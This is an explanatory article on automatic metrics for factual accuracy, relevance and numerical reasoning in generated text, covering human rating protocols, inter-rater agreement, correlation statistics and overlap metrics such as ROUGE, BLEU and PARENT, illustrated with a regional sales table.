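# Automatic metrics for factual correctness, relevance and numerical reasoning in generated text, and how well they track human judgement

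## What these metrics score, and in what kinds of text

An automatic metric scores a generated text without a human reading it. Researchers and companies use such metrics to compare programs that write text, now mostly large language models (LLMs), and to catch faults in their output. Some metrics assess grammar or style, while others assess content: whether the statements in a text are correct and worth making, and whether its sums and comparisons are right.

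Content metrics mostly apply to texts that are meant to describe a source, which can be a document, table, chart or image. For example, a summary describes an article, and a caption describes a photograph.

### The texts, and why programs score them

Even one-sentence summaries can contain errors. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, used BBC articles that each came with a single-sentence summary. They found that more than 70% of summaries written by systems of the time contained something the article did not support. Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, had language models summarise videos and found that most of the summaries left out the central event. In a second experiment, people watched a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later read an AI summary of it. Those who got a misleading summary remembered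 the accident less accurately than those who got a correct one.

Reports generated from tables are longer, often a full article with analysis and recommendations. Companies already get such reports from business-intelligence software, and *T2R-bench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) collects 457 real tables from 19 industries to test how well language models write them. Descriptions of charts help readers who cannot see the chart, and help other readers find its main point. These descriptions vary widely in depth, and *ChartFI* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale of four levels: what the axes show, statistics such as a peak value, visible trends, and explanations from outside the chart, such as the recession behind a fall in trade.

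These metrics also score long answers to questions. The most widely read are probably Google's AI Overviews, which appear above the ordinary search results and reach 2.5 billion people a month, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). Each one cites web pages as its sources. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, had a language model break about 7,500 of these answers into 98,020 statements and check each one against the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the statements.

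Checking generated text for factual errors by hand is expensive. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, paid three screened crowd workers to mark every factual error in 21 basketball stories that programs had written from game statistics. The workers found 418 errors, roughly 20 a story. A 300-word story cost about 30 dollars to check, plus half an hour of a researcher's time. Developers also use metrics for jobs where human raters would be far too slow. According to *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025), they use a metric's score as the reward when they train a model, to pick the best of several drafts, or to throw out poor training data.

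*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found that about 95% used automatic metrics. By 2025, more papers used a language model as a judge (46%) than used human raters (43%). *AutoMetrics* (2025) cites an earlier survey that counted 283 different metrics in 110 papers. In a sample of 50 papers, Yang and colleagues found that only between 21% and 36% of the mentions of a metric named the quality it was meant to measure. It is therefore worth defining these qualities carefully.

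### A sales table and a bad report

Suppose a company sells in four regions, and its accounts department produces this table of sales, in thousands of euros.

| Region | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| North | 120 | 150 |
| South | 200 | 210 |
| East | 80 | 120 |
| West | 160 | 90 |

A program turns the table into a short report:

> The table covers four regions. Total sales in 2025 came to €590,000. The North had the largest rise, from €120,000 to €150,000. Sales in the South grew from €200,000 to €220,000.

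The last figure is a copying mistake, since the table has 210 for the South in 2025. The total is also wrong, because 150 + 210 + 120 + 90 = 570. The copying mistake doesn't explain this, since using 220 for the South would give 580. Both figures for the North are right, but the comparison is wrong, because sales rose by 40 (50%) in the East and by only 30 (25%) in the North. The opening sentence is true but unnecessary. The text doesn't mention the West, where sales fell from 160 to 90, though a manager would want to know that first.

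A competent analyst with the same table might have written:

> Sales were almost flat in 2025, at €570,000 against €560,000 the year before. The East grew most, from €80,000 to €120,000. The West fell from €160,000 to €90,000.

The analyst's version can serve as a reference, which is a text, usually by a person, that acts as a model answer for comparison.

### Four qualities that come apart

Most checking is done on claims, which are single statements that a person or program can check separately. The sentence about the North contains at least three: sales there were €120,000 in 2024, they were €150,000 in 2025, and no other region rose by more. Two are true and one is false, so a single verdict on the whole sentence would not show which parts are correct. Xu and colleagues required each claim to state one proposition and to make sense without the rest of the text, which means replacing "it"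 or "they" with a name. Some errors are not contained in any single claim. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, give the example of a basketball story in which one player scored 18 points, "leading the Grizzlies", and Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points". Both totals are correct, but Thomas played for the other team, so the story misleads readers.

Factual accuracy is whether a text's claims are true, regardless of its source. Faithfulness is whether the source supports everything in the text. The two usually agree, but they can differ. Suppose the sales report also mentioned, correctly, that the West's biggest shop closed in March 2025. The claim would be accurate but unfaithful, because the table contains nothing about shops. Now suppose a clerk typed 90 into the table for the West when the true figure was 190. A report that sales there fell to €90,000 would be faithful to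 the table but false.

Such cases also occur in real texts. One of the summaries that Maynez and colleagues examined correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, though the article never gave the year. They define a hallucination as any content that the source does not support, and call this one factual. They are willing to accept factual hallucinations that improve a summary. Thomson and Reiter likewise told their annotators to mark what was untrue in the world, so a program that correctly guessed a team's next opponent without any information about the fixture had not made an error. They thought this was closer to what users want, but acknowledged that others disagree. The stricter standard is clearly right for some texts. *SCOPE* (2025) mentions medical transcription, where the output has to match the record and even a well-informed addition is a distortion.

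The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) points out that some authors use "factuality" to mean agreement with world knowledge, while others use it to mean agreement with the source, which is the same as faithfulness. Two papers can therefore both report a factuality score but measure different things.

How much the difference between faithfulness and accuracy matters depends on how often unsupported claims are true. In the 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues, over 90% of what the systems added from outside the article was wrong, so a test of faithfulness was also a decent test of accuracy. But the models with the most prior training on other text had the highest share of true additions. Current models contain far more factual knowledge, so a faithfulness metric probably flags more true statements now than it would have then.

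"Unsupported" also covers both claims that the source contradicts and claims that it doesn't address. The table contradicts the South's €220,000 but doesn't mention the shop. In the AI Overviews study, 11.0% of claims failed. For 4.1 percentage points of these, a cited page contradicted the claim or the cited pages conflicted on it. For the other 7.0 points, the retrieved text did not address the matter. Readers have more reason to worry about the first group, and a metric that returns one figure for both doesn't show how large that group is.

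Relevance is whether a text says what matters for its purpose and leaves out what does not. Raters for *SummEval* (2020), a study of summary evaluation, were told to check whether a summary contains "all and only" the important points. A text can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. The remark that the table covers four regions fails the "only". The omission of the West fails the "all", which concerns coverage, the share of the important content that a text includes. A text can also be entirely faithful and accurate but useless, as the report would be if it were cut to its first sentence.

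What counts as important depends partly on the reader. A tax inspector might want the total and not care which region grew. *OpeNLGauge* (2025), a paper on a metric built from language models, calls relevance more subjective than consistency with the source because it can be unclear what a summary should include. But there is some agreement about what matters. Zhang and colleagues observed that professional reports on the same table and question tend to share their main conclusions and the data behind them, though they differ in wording and layout.

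Numerical reasoning, as a quality of a text, is whether the quantities and comparisons that the text derives from its data really follow from that data. It covers sums, differences, percentages and rankings. Thomson and Reiter separate errors in copying a number from errors in calculating one, and found both common in their basketball stories. The South's figure in the sales report is a copying error and the total is a calculating error. Words can carry arithmetic as well. "Largest" stands for a comparison of four differences, and "most" has a definition that a program can evaluate. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, write it as

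$$most(R, S) \iff |R \cap S| > \tfrac{1}{2}|R|$$

where R is the set of things under discussion and S is the set of things with the stated property. Take "sales rose in most regions". R is the four regions and S is the regions whose sales rose. Three regions belong to both sets, three is more than half of four, and the statement is true. "Sales rose in all regions" requires every member of R to belong to S, and the West does not.

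A wrong total is also inaccurate and unfaithful, but numerical reasoning is worth treating separately because checks that work for other claims can miss numerical errors. Eida and colleagues asked four language models for 20 statements about each of 100 tables. They recorded whether each statement referred only to variables, categories and values present in the table (grounding) and whether it was true of the table. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 100% on grounding and 48.7% on truth. Over 90% of statements from the larger of the two OpenAI models were true. Similarly, in the sales report, a check that every figure appears somewhere in the table would pass the false sentence about the North and reject the correct total of 570, which no cell contains.

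### Metrics that need a reference and metrics that need only the source

A reference-based metric compares the generated text with one or more references. A reference-free metric needs no references and usually uses the generated text and its source. A few use the generated text alone, which can reveal little beyond fluency. Both types are widely used, and the collection behind *AutoMetrics* contains 29 reference-based and 19 reference-free metrics.

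Reference-based metrics assume that the more similar a text is to the reference, the better it is, as *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) points out. This is often reasonable for a short factual answer but shaky for a report, because many good reports can be written about the same table. "Sales rose in three of the four regions" is true and useful, but the analyst's version above does not contain it, so a comparison with that version would give it little credit. Because of this variety, Zhang and colleagues replaced whole reference reports with a checked list of key points, about five for each question. The list is still a reference, but it leaves the writer free to choose the wording. References can also be unfaithful to their source. In the BBC data, the journalists' own summaries often contain true details that the article lacks, and a program that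 sticks to the article cannot match them.

A metric that doesn't use a reference saves the work of writing one and can score texts for which no model answer exists. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) note in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* that a summary can be judged against its source document alone. Answers to an open question with no document attached, however, have to be checked against a known correct answer.

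Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) raise a more basic objection in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*. They argue that using a reference-free metric amounts to using one text-generating model to evaluate another. Such a metric favours models that resemble its own, and it can give lower scores to better texts, including ones that people wrote. A developer could also search directly for the output with the highest score. They recommend using these metrics to diagnose faults, but not to measure progress. The objection is strongest when the score comes from a model's overall rating of quality, and much weaker when it comes from a program that checks specific figures, such as one that adds up four cells and gets 570.

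Five mechanisms account for the metrics in use, often in combination:

- Comparison with a reference measures how much wording or meaning a text shares with a model answer.
- Testing against a source relies on a verifier, a model that decides whether given evidence supports a claim.
- Splitting into claims breaks a long text into single statements and counts how many of them pass such a test.
- Grading by a language model uses an LLM judge, which is a large language model with a prompt to grade a text, compare two texts or mark errors.
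- Computation over data recalculates a text's figures and rankings from the table itself.

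## How people rate generated text, and how agreement with them is computed

Researchers test a metric by collecting human judgements of some texts, running the metric on the same texts and calculating how well its scores agree with the judgements. The result depends on the quality of the human judgements and, more than one might expect, on the formula used to calculate agreement.

### Ratings, labels, error marks and preferences

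Most human judgements of generated text take one of four forms. A rating is a number on a scale, often from 1 to 5, for a quality such as relevance. A label is an answer, usually yes or no, to a fixed question about a text or one of its sentences. An error span is the exact words that a rater marks as wrong. A preference is a choice between two texts.

A rater might give the flawed sales report 2 out of 5 for accuracy, which doesn't tell a developer what went wrong. Labelling whether the table supports each of its four sentences would give yes, no, no and no. Error spans would mark "€590,000", "largest" and "€220,000", which is far more helpful. But spans can't mark the missing West, because the report has no words about it. That omission can only lower a rating of the whole text or make the report lose a comparison with the analyst's version.

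*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024. Labels and other categories were the most common form (28 evaluations), ahead of rating scales (14), error spans (12) and comparisons of two texts (5).

### Marking every error in a basketball story

Marking error spans takes the most work. Thomson and Reiter designed their protocol for basketball stories as a gold standard, a slow but trustworthy method that researchers can check faster ones against. Researchers later used it this way in a shared task on accuracy.

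The researchers recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and had most success with highly rated workers who held a US bachelor's degree. Each candidate first annotated a story whose errors were already known, and had to find at least 70% of them. Of the 18 people who tried, ten made no effort, four failed and four passed. Three of those who passed took the job.

The three workers labelled each error they marked with a type and wrote a correction. The types were wrong number, wrong name (which included days of the week), wrong word (such as "strong" for a half in which the team played badly), misleading context, not checkable, and other. The researchers kept these categories simple because more linguistic ones had confused some annotators in a pilot.

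Some sentences have more than one valid correction. Suppose a story gives Lou Williams 30 points and 6 rebounds, but those figures belong to another player, Solomon Hill. A worker could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. The instructions were to choose the reading with the fewest errors, so the worker should mark the name.

Finally, the researchers merged the three sets of marks. They reconciled trivial differences, such as "Boston Celtics" against "the Boston Celtics", and corrected types that broke their guidelines. They settled the remaining disagreements by majority vote. Using five workers instead of three had made little difference to the results.

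Each story cost roughly 30 dollars to annotate. Three workers earned 8 dollars each for an estimated 25 minutes of work, and the rest was Amazon's fee. The researchers also annotated every story themselves as a check, which took 20 to 30 minutes per story.

| Type of error | Errors | All three workers agreed on the type | One worker marked nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 | 124 | 42 |
| Name | 105 | 75 | 21 |
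| Word | 80 | 29 | 27 |
| Context | 19 | 7 | 9 |
| Not checkable | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Other | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The remaining 21 of the 418 errors had no majority type.

### How far raters agree, and why they differ

All three workers agreed on about two thirds of the wrong numbers but on only 36% of the wrong words. Numbers can be checked against the record, whereas the use of a word like "strong" is partly a matter of opinion. In the most common disagreement, one worker had marked nothing. When Thomson and Reiter looked at these cases, they found that the worker had usually just missed the error. Majority voting discards any error that only one worker notices, so even this gold standard probably undercounts errors.

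Raw percentages of agreement can mislead, because raters sometimes agree by luck. Suppose two people label 100 sentences, and each calls 90 of them supported. By chance alone they would agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa statistics measure how far agreement goes beyond that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance would produce. If the two people agree on 84 sentences, κ is only 0.11.

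Versions of kappa differ in how they estimate chance agreement, as Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond correlation*. Randolph's kappa treats every label as equally likely, which would make $p_e$ 0.5 in this example and raise kappa to 0.68. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha estimate chance agreement from the labels that raters gave. Alpha can also treat ratings of 1 and 2 as closer than ratings of 1 and 4. For the types of error in the basketball stories, Fleiss' kappa was a high 0.79, though the corrections that the researchers made first probably raised it.

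Vague instructions are another cause of disagreement. Schmidtová and colleagues found five papers that gave no definition of hallucination, and 11 that left it unclear what raters should check the text against. In one scoring guide, a text got the worse score "even if there is one stuff that is not correct". Only six evaluations gave raters examples. Even with clear instructions, people can interpret the same word differently. In the basketball pilot, some annotators took a team's "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two. Raters may also mistake fluent or confident prose for accurate prose, which seems most likely when they give a quick overall rating.

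It is hard to know how common low agreement is, because 27 of the 64 evaluations reported no agreement figure. Of the rest, 20 had high agreement, 15 medium and only 2 low. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that researchers with poor figures leave them out. They want reviewers to stop rejecting papers for low agreement, since careful raters can disagree when a question is subjective or a text is ambiguous.

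### What noisy ratings do to a correlation

However good a metric is, random errors in the ratings limit how well it can correlate with them. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, works out this limit for essay marking. The starting point is classical test theory, which treats each rating as a true score plus random error. Reliability, written ρ, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from the true scores. Imagine a perfect metric that returned the true score T for every text. Its correlation with the observed ratings Y would be

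$$\mathrm{corr}(T, Y) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_Y} = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_Y} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

The first step works because the errors are uncorrelated with T, so the covariance of T and Y equals the variance of T.

More raters raise the limit, because their errors partly cancel out. If one rater has reliability $\rho_1$, the average of n raters has

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho_1}{1 + (n-1)\rho_1}$$

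This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With $\rho_1$ = 0.5, the highest possible correlation is 0.71 for a single rater, 0.87 for the average of three and 0.95 for the average of ten. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study in semantics, estimates that a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item out of context and 25 to 29 per item in context.

Researchers often treat the agreement between two people as the most that a metric could achieve, but Uto shows that this is too low. With $\rho_1$ = 0.5, two raters correlate with each other at 0.5, while a perfect metric would correlate with their average at 0.82. A metric exactly as noisy as one rater would reach 0.58. So a metric that scores 0.55 has beaten the human figure and is still less reliable than either human. In a simulation with noisy raters on a scale from 0 to 10, two raters agreed at 0.68 and an ideal scorer reached 0.89. (These figures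 are quadratic weighted kappas, a version of kappa for ordered scales.)

Noise in the ratings does not always explain a poor correlation. *IndicQE-APE* (2026), a benchmark of translation quality for Indian languages, includes a group of segments whose ratings have a reliability of only 0.534. That caps the correlation at 0.731, but the systems it tested reached 0.234.

All of this assumes that raters' errors are random. If every rater gives extra credit for fluent prose, averaging over more raters does not remove the bias, and a metric with the same bias will look better than it is.

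Disagreement among raters can also make a metric look better than it is. Elangovan and colleagues used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which five people had labelled whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Over all pairs, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 between the people and 0.72 between the majority human label and the majority label from a language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which makes the model look as good as a person. But on the 58% of pairs where all five people agreed, the model's alpha was only 0.83. The human alpha for those pairs is 1.00 because they were selected for agreement, so it isn't a fair target, but the model still disagreed with the unanimous label 11% of the time. On the pairs that divided people most, the human alpha was 0.04 and the model's was 0.37. Part of the reason is that when two people disagree, even a random third label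 agrees with them at least as much as they agree with each other. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for items where people agreed and items where they didn't.

### Wrong labels in benchmarks

Some human labels are wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, each with a document, a statement and a human label for whether the document supports the statement. They ran four language models on every example and found 344 where a model disagreed with the label and three LLM judges rated its reasoning as sound. The researchers checked these by hand, with two people per example, and concluded that 117 labels (6.7% of the collection) were wrong, 159 examples (9.1%) were ambiguous, and the model was wrong in the other 68.

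Some examples are hard to judge because they are ambiguous. A document might give only a surname where the statement gives a full name, or 1000.3 where the statement has 1000. The two people checking each disputed example agreed only 52.4% of the time in their first round.

After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth among nine verifiers, behind three larger models. The true share of wrong labels may be higher, because this method finds them only where a model's verdict differed from the label. It may also favour large language models a little, since their verdicts determined which labels were reviewed.

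Wrong labels matter more as metrics improve, because they account for a larger share of the remaining apparent errors. This has already happened in image recognition. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined a sample of 598 pictures from the ImageNet-Hard benchmark and found that 31% to 37% of the five most accurate models' errors were on pictures its judges considered mislabelled. Mistakes also spread from one benchmark to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in later benchmarks whose makers had assumed the old answers were correct.

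### Precision, recall and balanced accuracy

When people have given labels or marked errors, researchers can calculate a metric's precision, the share of its reported errors that are real, and its recall, the share of real errors that it reports.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

TP is the number of errors the metric correctly reports, FP the number of false alarms, and FN the number of errors it misses.

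Thomson and Reiter used recall and precision to test Relation Generation, a metric that extracts facts from a basketball story and looks them up in the game data. Recall was 34% and precision 57% for wrong numbers, compared with 39% and 76% for wrong names. The metric could not detect the other types of error. Earlier papers had reported Relation Generation scores above 90% for their systems, but such scores are hard to trust when the metric misses most of the errors.

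Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide when most claims are fine. Suppose that 10 of 100 claims are unsupported, which is close to the rate in Google's AI Overviews. A verifier that approves everything is 90% accurate. A second verifier catches 8 of the 10 and raises 9 false alarms among the other 90. Its accuracy is 89%, slightly lower, though it is obviously the more useful of the two. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of unsupported claims that the verifier gets right and the share of supported claims that it gets right:

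$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

TN is the number of supported claims that the verifier passes. The first verifier now gets 50% and the second gets 85%. Seo and colleagues use macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, for a similar purpose. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R).

Unlike balanced accuracy, precision depends on how common errors are. In the example, the second verifier's precision is 8 out of 17, or 47%. If a better program got only one claim in 100 wrong, the same verifier would raise about 12 false alarms for every real error it caught. Its precision would fall to about 7%, while its balanced accuracy would stay at 85%.

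### Three correlation coefficients and the problem of ties

For ratings and scores on a scale, researchers use correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1. Let $h_i$ be the human rating of text i and $m_i$ the metric's score for it, with $\bar h$ and $\bar m$ as the averages. Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}}$$

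One extreme point can dominate the Pearson correlation. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, added a single distant point to a noisy set of scores and got a Pearson correlation of 0.99 but a Kendall coefficient of 0.82.

Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's r applied to ranks, so it rewards any metric that puts texts in the right order, whatever the size of the gaps. Texts with equal scores share the average of their ranks. When there are no ties, the formula simplifies to

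$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of text i and n is the number of texts.

Kendall's tau works with pairs of texts. A pair is concordant if the human ratings and the metric put the same text ahead, and discordant if they put different texts ahead. The version called tau-b is

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)}}$$

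C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs. $T_h$ is the number of pairs tied only in the human ratings, and $T_m$ is the number tied only in the metric's scores. Pairs tied in both are not counted.

Tau-b gives a metric no credit for correctly scoring two texts as equal. In an example from Deutsch and colleagues, people give six texts the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which is wrong about only one of the 15 pairs. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which is wrong about the six pairs that people scored as equal. Tau-b is almost the same for both, at 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues prefer pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that a metric correctly orders or correctly ties, which is 93% for the first metric and 60% for the second. Real data contain many ties. In one set of English-to-German translations, people gave equal scores to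 53% of the pairs, and a metric based on GPT-4 gave equal scores to 70%.

If all the texts in a group have the same score, none of the three coefficients is defined, and researchers usually leave the group out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues showed that a developer could exploit this by rounding a metric's scores until difficult groups became ties, which greatly raised the metric's average correlation.

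### One metric, several answers

Suppose three systems each write a report on the same two tables. People rate the reports from 1 to 5, and a metric scores them on the same scale.

| System | Human ratings | Metric scores | Human average | Metric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3, 5 | 5, 3 | 4 | 4 |

The averages match exactly, so the system-level Pearson correlation is 1.0.

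Now pool the six reports and ignore who wrote them. Both sets of scores have an average of 3. The products of the deviations from that average add up to −2, and the squared deviations add up to 10 on each side. The item-level Pearson correlation is therefore

$$r = \frac{-2}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = -0.2$$

Of the 15 pairs of reports, 6 are concordant and 7 discordant. One is tied only in the human ratings and one only in the metric's scores. So

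$$\tau_b = \frac{6 - 7}{\sqrt{14 \times 14}} \approx -0.07$$

Spearman's coefficient is −0.26. The metric ranks the systems in the same order as people do, but it ranks the tables in the opposite order. People rated every system's second report two points higher than its first, while the metric scored it two points lower.

*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes two further ways to group the scores. One compares the three systems on each table and averages over the tables, which gives a correlation of +1. The other compares each system's own two reports and averages over the systems, which gives −1. Gao and colleagues call this last grouping "item level" and the pooled one "global level", so readers have to check how each paper defines its terms.

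The right grouping depends on how the metric will be used. Someone choosing between systems needs the system-level figure. A developer who generates several drafts from one table and keeps the best needs the correlation within each table. The pooled figure matters most for catching bad reports before publication, and this metric would be useless for that purpose.

The gap is large for real metrics too. Across 30 sets of human ratings, Gao and colleagues found that a GPT-4 judge's correlation with the ratings averaged about 0.92 at system level but only 0.35 among texts from a single system. For BERTScore, an older metric that compares a text with a reference, the averages were 0.60 and −0.02. System-level correlations tend to be higher because averaging over many texts removes much of the noise.

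Gao and colleagues also compared 12 combinations of grouping and coefficient. Pooled Pearson was best at telling metrics apart and gave the most stable rankings, so it is a reasonable default for comparing metrics. But pooling can mislead when the texts come from different collections. In *IndicQE-APE*, two metrics correlated less well with human ratings on two pooled batches of translations than on either batch alone, because people rated the first batch higher and the metrics scored the second higher.

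### Few systems, similar systems and missing intervals

System-level correlations are usually computed from very few data points. Three systems can be ranked in only six ways, so a metric that ranked them at random would match the human ranking exactly one time in six. Even SummEval, one of the most widely used collections of human ratings for summaries, covers 16 systems.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain such a correlation is. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, calculated intervals by bootstrapping. They drew systems and source documents at random from the original data, with repeats allowed, until they had a new dataset of the same size, then recalculated the correlation. They repeated this many times and took the range that held the middle 95% of the results. For ROUGE-2, which counts the two-word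 sequences a summary shares with a reference, the interval for Kendall's coefficient on SummEval was −0.09 to 0.84. The metric might put as few as 9% or as many as 54% of the pairs of systems in the wrong order. On an older dataset with 58 systems, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74.

Resampling both systems and documents gives more reliable confidence intervals than resampling documents alone. On one dataset, Deutsch and colleagues' 95% intervals contained the correlation for new systems and documents 68% of the time when they resampled only the documents, and 94% of the time when they resampled both. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) also found wide intervals for summarisation metrics, and showed that larger samples narrow them. Many papers give no interval, so readers can't tell whether a metric with a correlation of 0.60 is really better than one with 0.55.

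Correlations also shrink when the systems are close in quality, because the noise is large compared with the real differences. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, recalculated Kendall's coefficient on SummEval for only the 20% of system pairs with the closest scores. It fell from 0.77 to 0.42 for BERTScore, and from 0.45 to 0.08 for ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words. These pairs were less than half a ROUGE point apart, and papers on new systems reported an average improvement of half a point. Sixteen systems give only about 24 such pairs, so the figures are rough. But on a second dataset the drop for ROUGE-1 was even larger, from 0.73 to 0.

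Faithfulness ratings are especially likely to have a narrow range, because most summaries get nearly full marks. When Gao and colleagues rescaled SummEval's ratings to a 0–1 scale, consistency with the source averaged 0.92 and relevance 0.69. The share of ties was 67% for consistency and 13% for relevance. A metric's low correlation with the consistency ratings may therefore be due as much to how little the summaries differ in consistency as to the metric itself.

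Every correlation coefficient can misrepresent how well a metric agrees with human ratings. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) points out that rank correlations heavily penalise a metric for swapping two nearly equal systems. For this reason, the organisers of the main competition for translation metrics switched to Pearson's r at system level in 2014, but a single very bad system can inflate that coefficient. Oliva and colleagues found that nearly all papers introducing new metrics reported good correlations, but that they used different datasets, levels and coefficients. A metric with a published correlation of 0.8 may therefore be no better than one with 0.4.

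## Comparing the text with a reference: shared words and embedding similarity

The oldest metrics still in wide use count the words that a generated text shares with a reference. Newer ones compare meanings using a language model's numerical representation of each word, or are trained on human ratings to predict a score. All of them measure similarity to the reference, so they can give a false sentence a high score if it closely resembles a true one.

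### Counting shared word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n words in a row. ROUGE, which dates from 2004 and is mostly used for summaries, measures how many of the reference's n-grams also occur in the generated text:

$$\text{ROUGE-}n\ \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(c_{\text{ref}}(g),\, c_{\text{gen}}(g)\big)}{\sum_g c_{\text{ref}}(g)}$$

Here g stands for each distinct n-gram in the reference, and the two counts are how often g occurs in the reference and in the generated text. Dividing by the number of n-grams in the generated text instead gives precision. ROUGE-L replaces the numerator with the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.

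The analyst's reference for the sales table includes the sentence "The East grew most, from €80,000 to €120,000". That is eight words, if each amount counts as one. Here is the recall of three sentences that a program might have written instead:

| Generated sentence | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The North had the largest rise, from €120,000 to €150,000 | No | 0.50 | 0 | 0.38 |
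| The biggest gain came in the East, up €40,000 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| The North grew most, from €80,000 to €120,000 | No | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

The first sentence comes from the flawed report. It shares "the", "from", "to" and "€120,000" with the reference, but the match on €120,000 is a coincidence, since the North started at that figure and the East finished at it. The true sentence has the lowest ROUGE-1 score because it uses different words. The third sentence has the highest score even though it gets the main fact wrong.

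BLEU, a translation metric from 2002, is built on precision. It combines n-grams of one to four words:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\big(1,\, e^{1-r/c}\big)\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $p_n$ is the share of the generated n-grams that match the reference, c is the length of the generated text and r the length of the reference. The first factor is a brevity penalty. Without it, a program could get a high score by writing a few safe words. BLEU normally adds up the matches over a whole test set before dividing, because a single sentence often shares no four-word sequence with its reference and would score zero. A related metric, chrF, counts sequences of characters, so it gives partial credit when only the ending of a word differs.

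*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how word counting fails on paraphrases. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

### Why a reversed statement keeps its score

Suppose the reference is "The East outgrew the West" and a program writes "The West outgrew the East". Every word matches, so ROUGE-1 is 1.0. Three of the four two-word sequences also match, so ROUGE-2 is 0.75.

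Longer phrases make this worse. Take any sentence of the form "A outperforms B", where A has a words and B has b words. Swapping A and B leaves the sequences inside each phrase intact, and only those that include the verb can change. The sentence has a + b two-word sequences, and at most two of them include the verb, so

$$\text{ROUGE-2} \geq 1 - \frac{2}{a+b}$$

If both phrases are ten words long, the reversed sentence scores at least 0.90 on ROUGE-2 and at least 0.88 on BLEU, even though a reader would call it completely wrong.

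### PARENT and incomplete references

*Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019) introduced PARENT, a metric that compares the generated text with both the reference and the table, because references can be incomplete or unfaithful to the table.

For precision, an n-gram from the generated text gets full credit if the reference contains it. Otherwise it gets credit according to how many of its words the table contains. PARENT's recall has two parts, as the appendix to *ToTTo* (2020), a dataset of table descriptions, explains. One part measures how much of the reference the text covers, and the other rewards phrases from the table whether or not the reference has them. A weight λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

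$$R = R_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\lambda} \times R_{\text{table}}^{\,\lambda}$$

In ToTTo, highlighted cells show which part of the table to describe. Its version of PARENT uses only those cells to compute the table part of recall, so a program gains nothing by listing the rest of the table.

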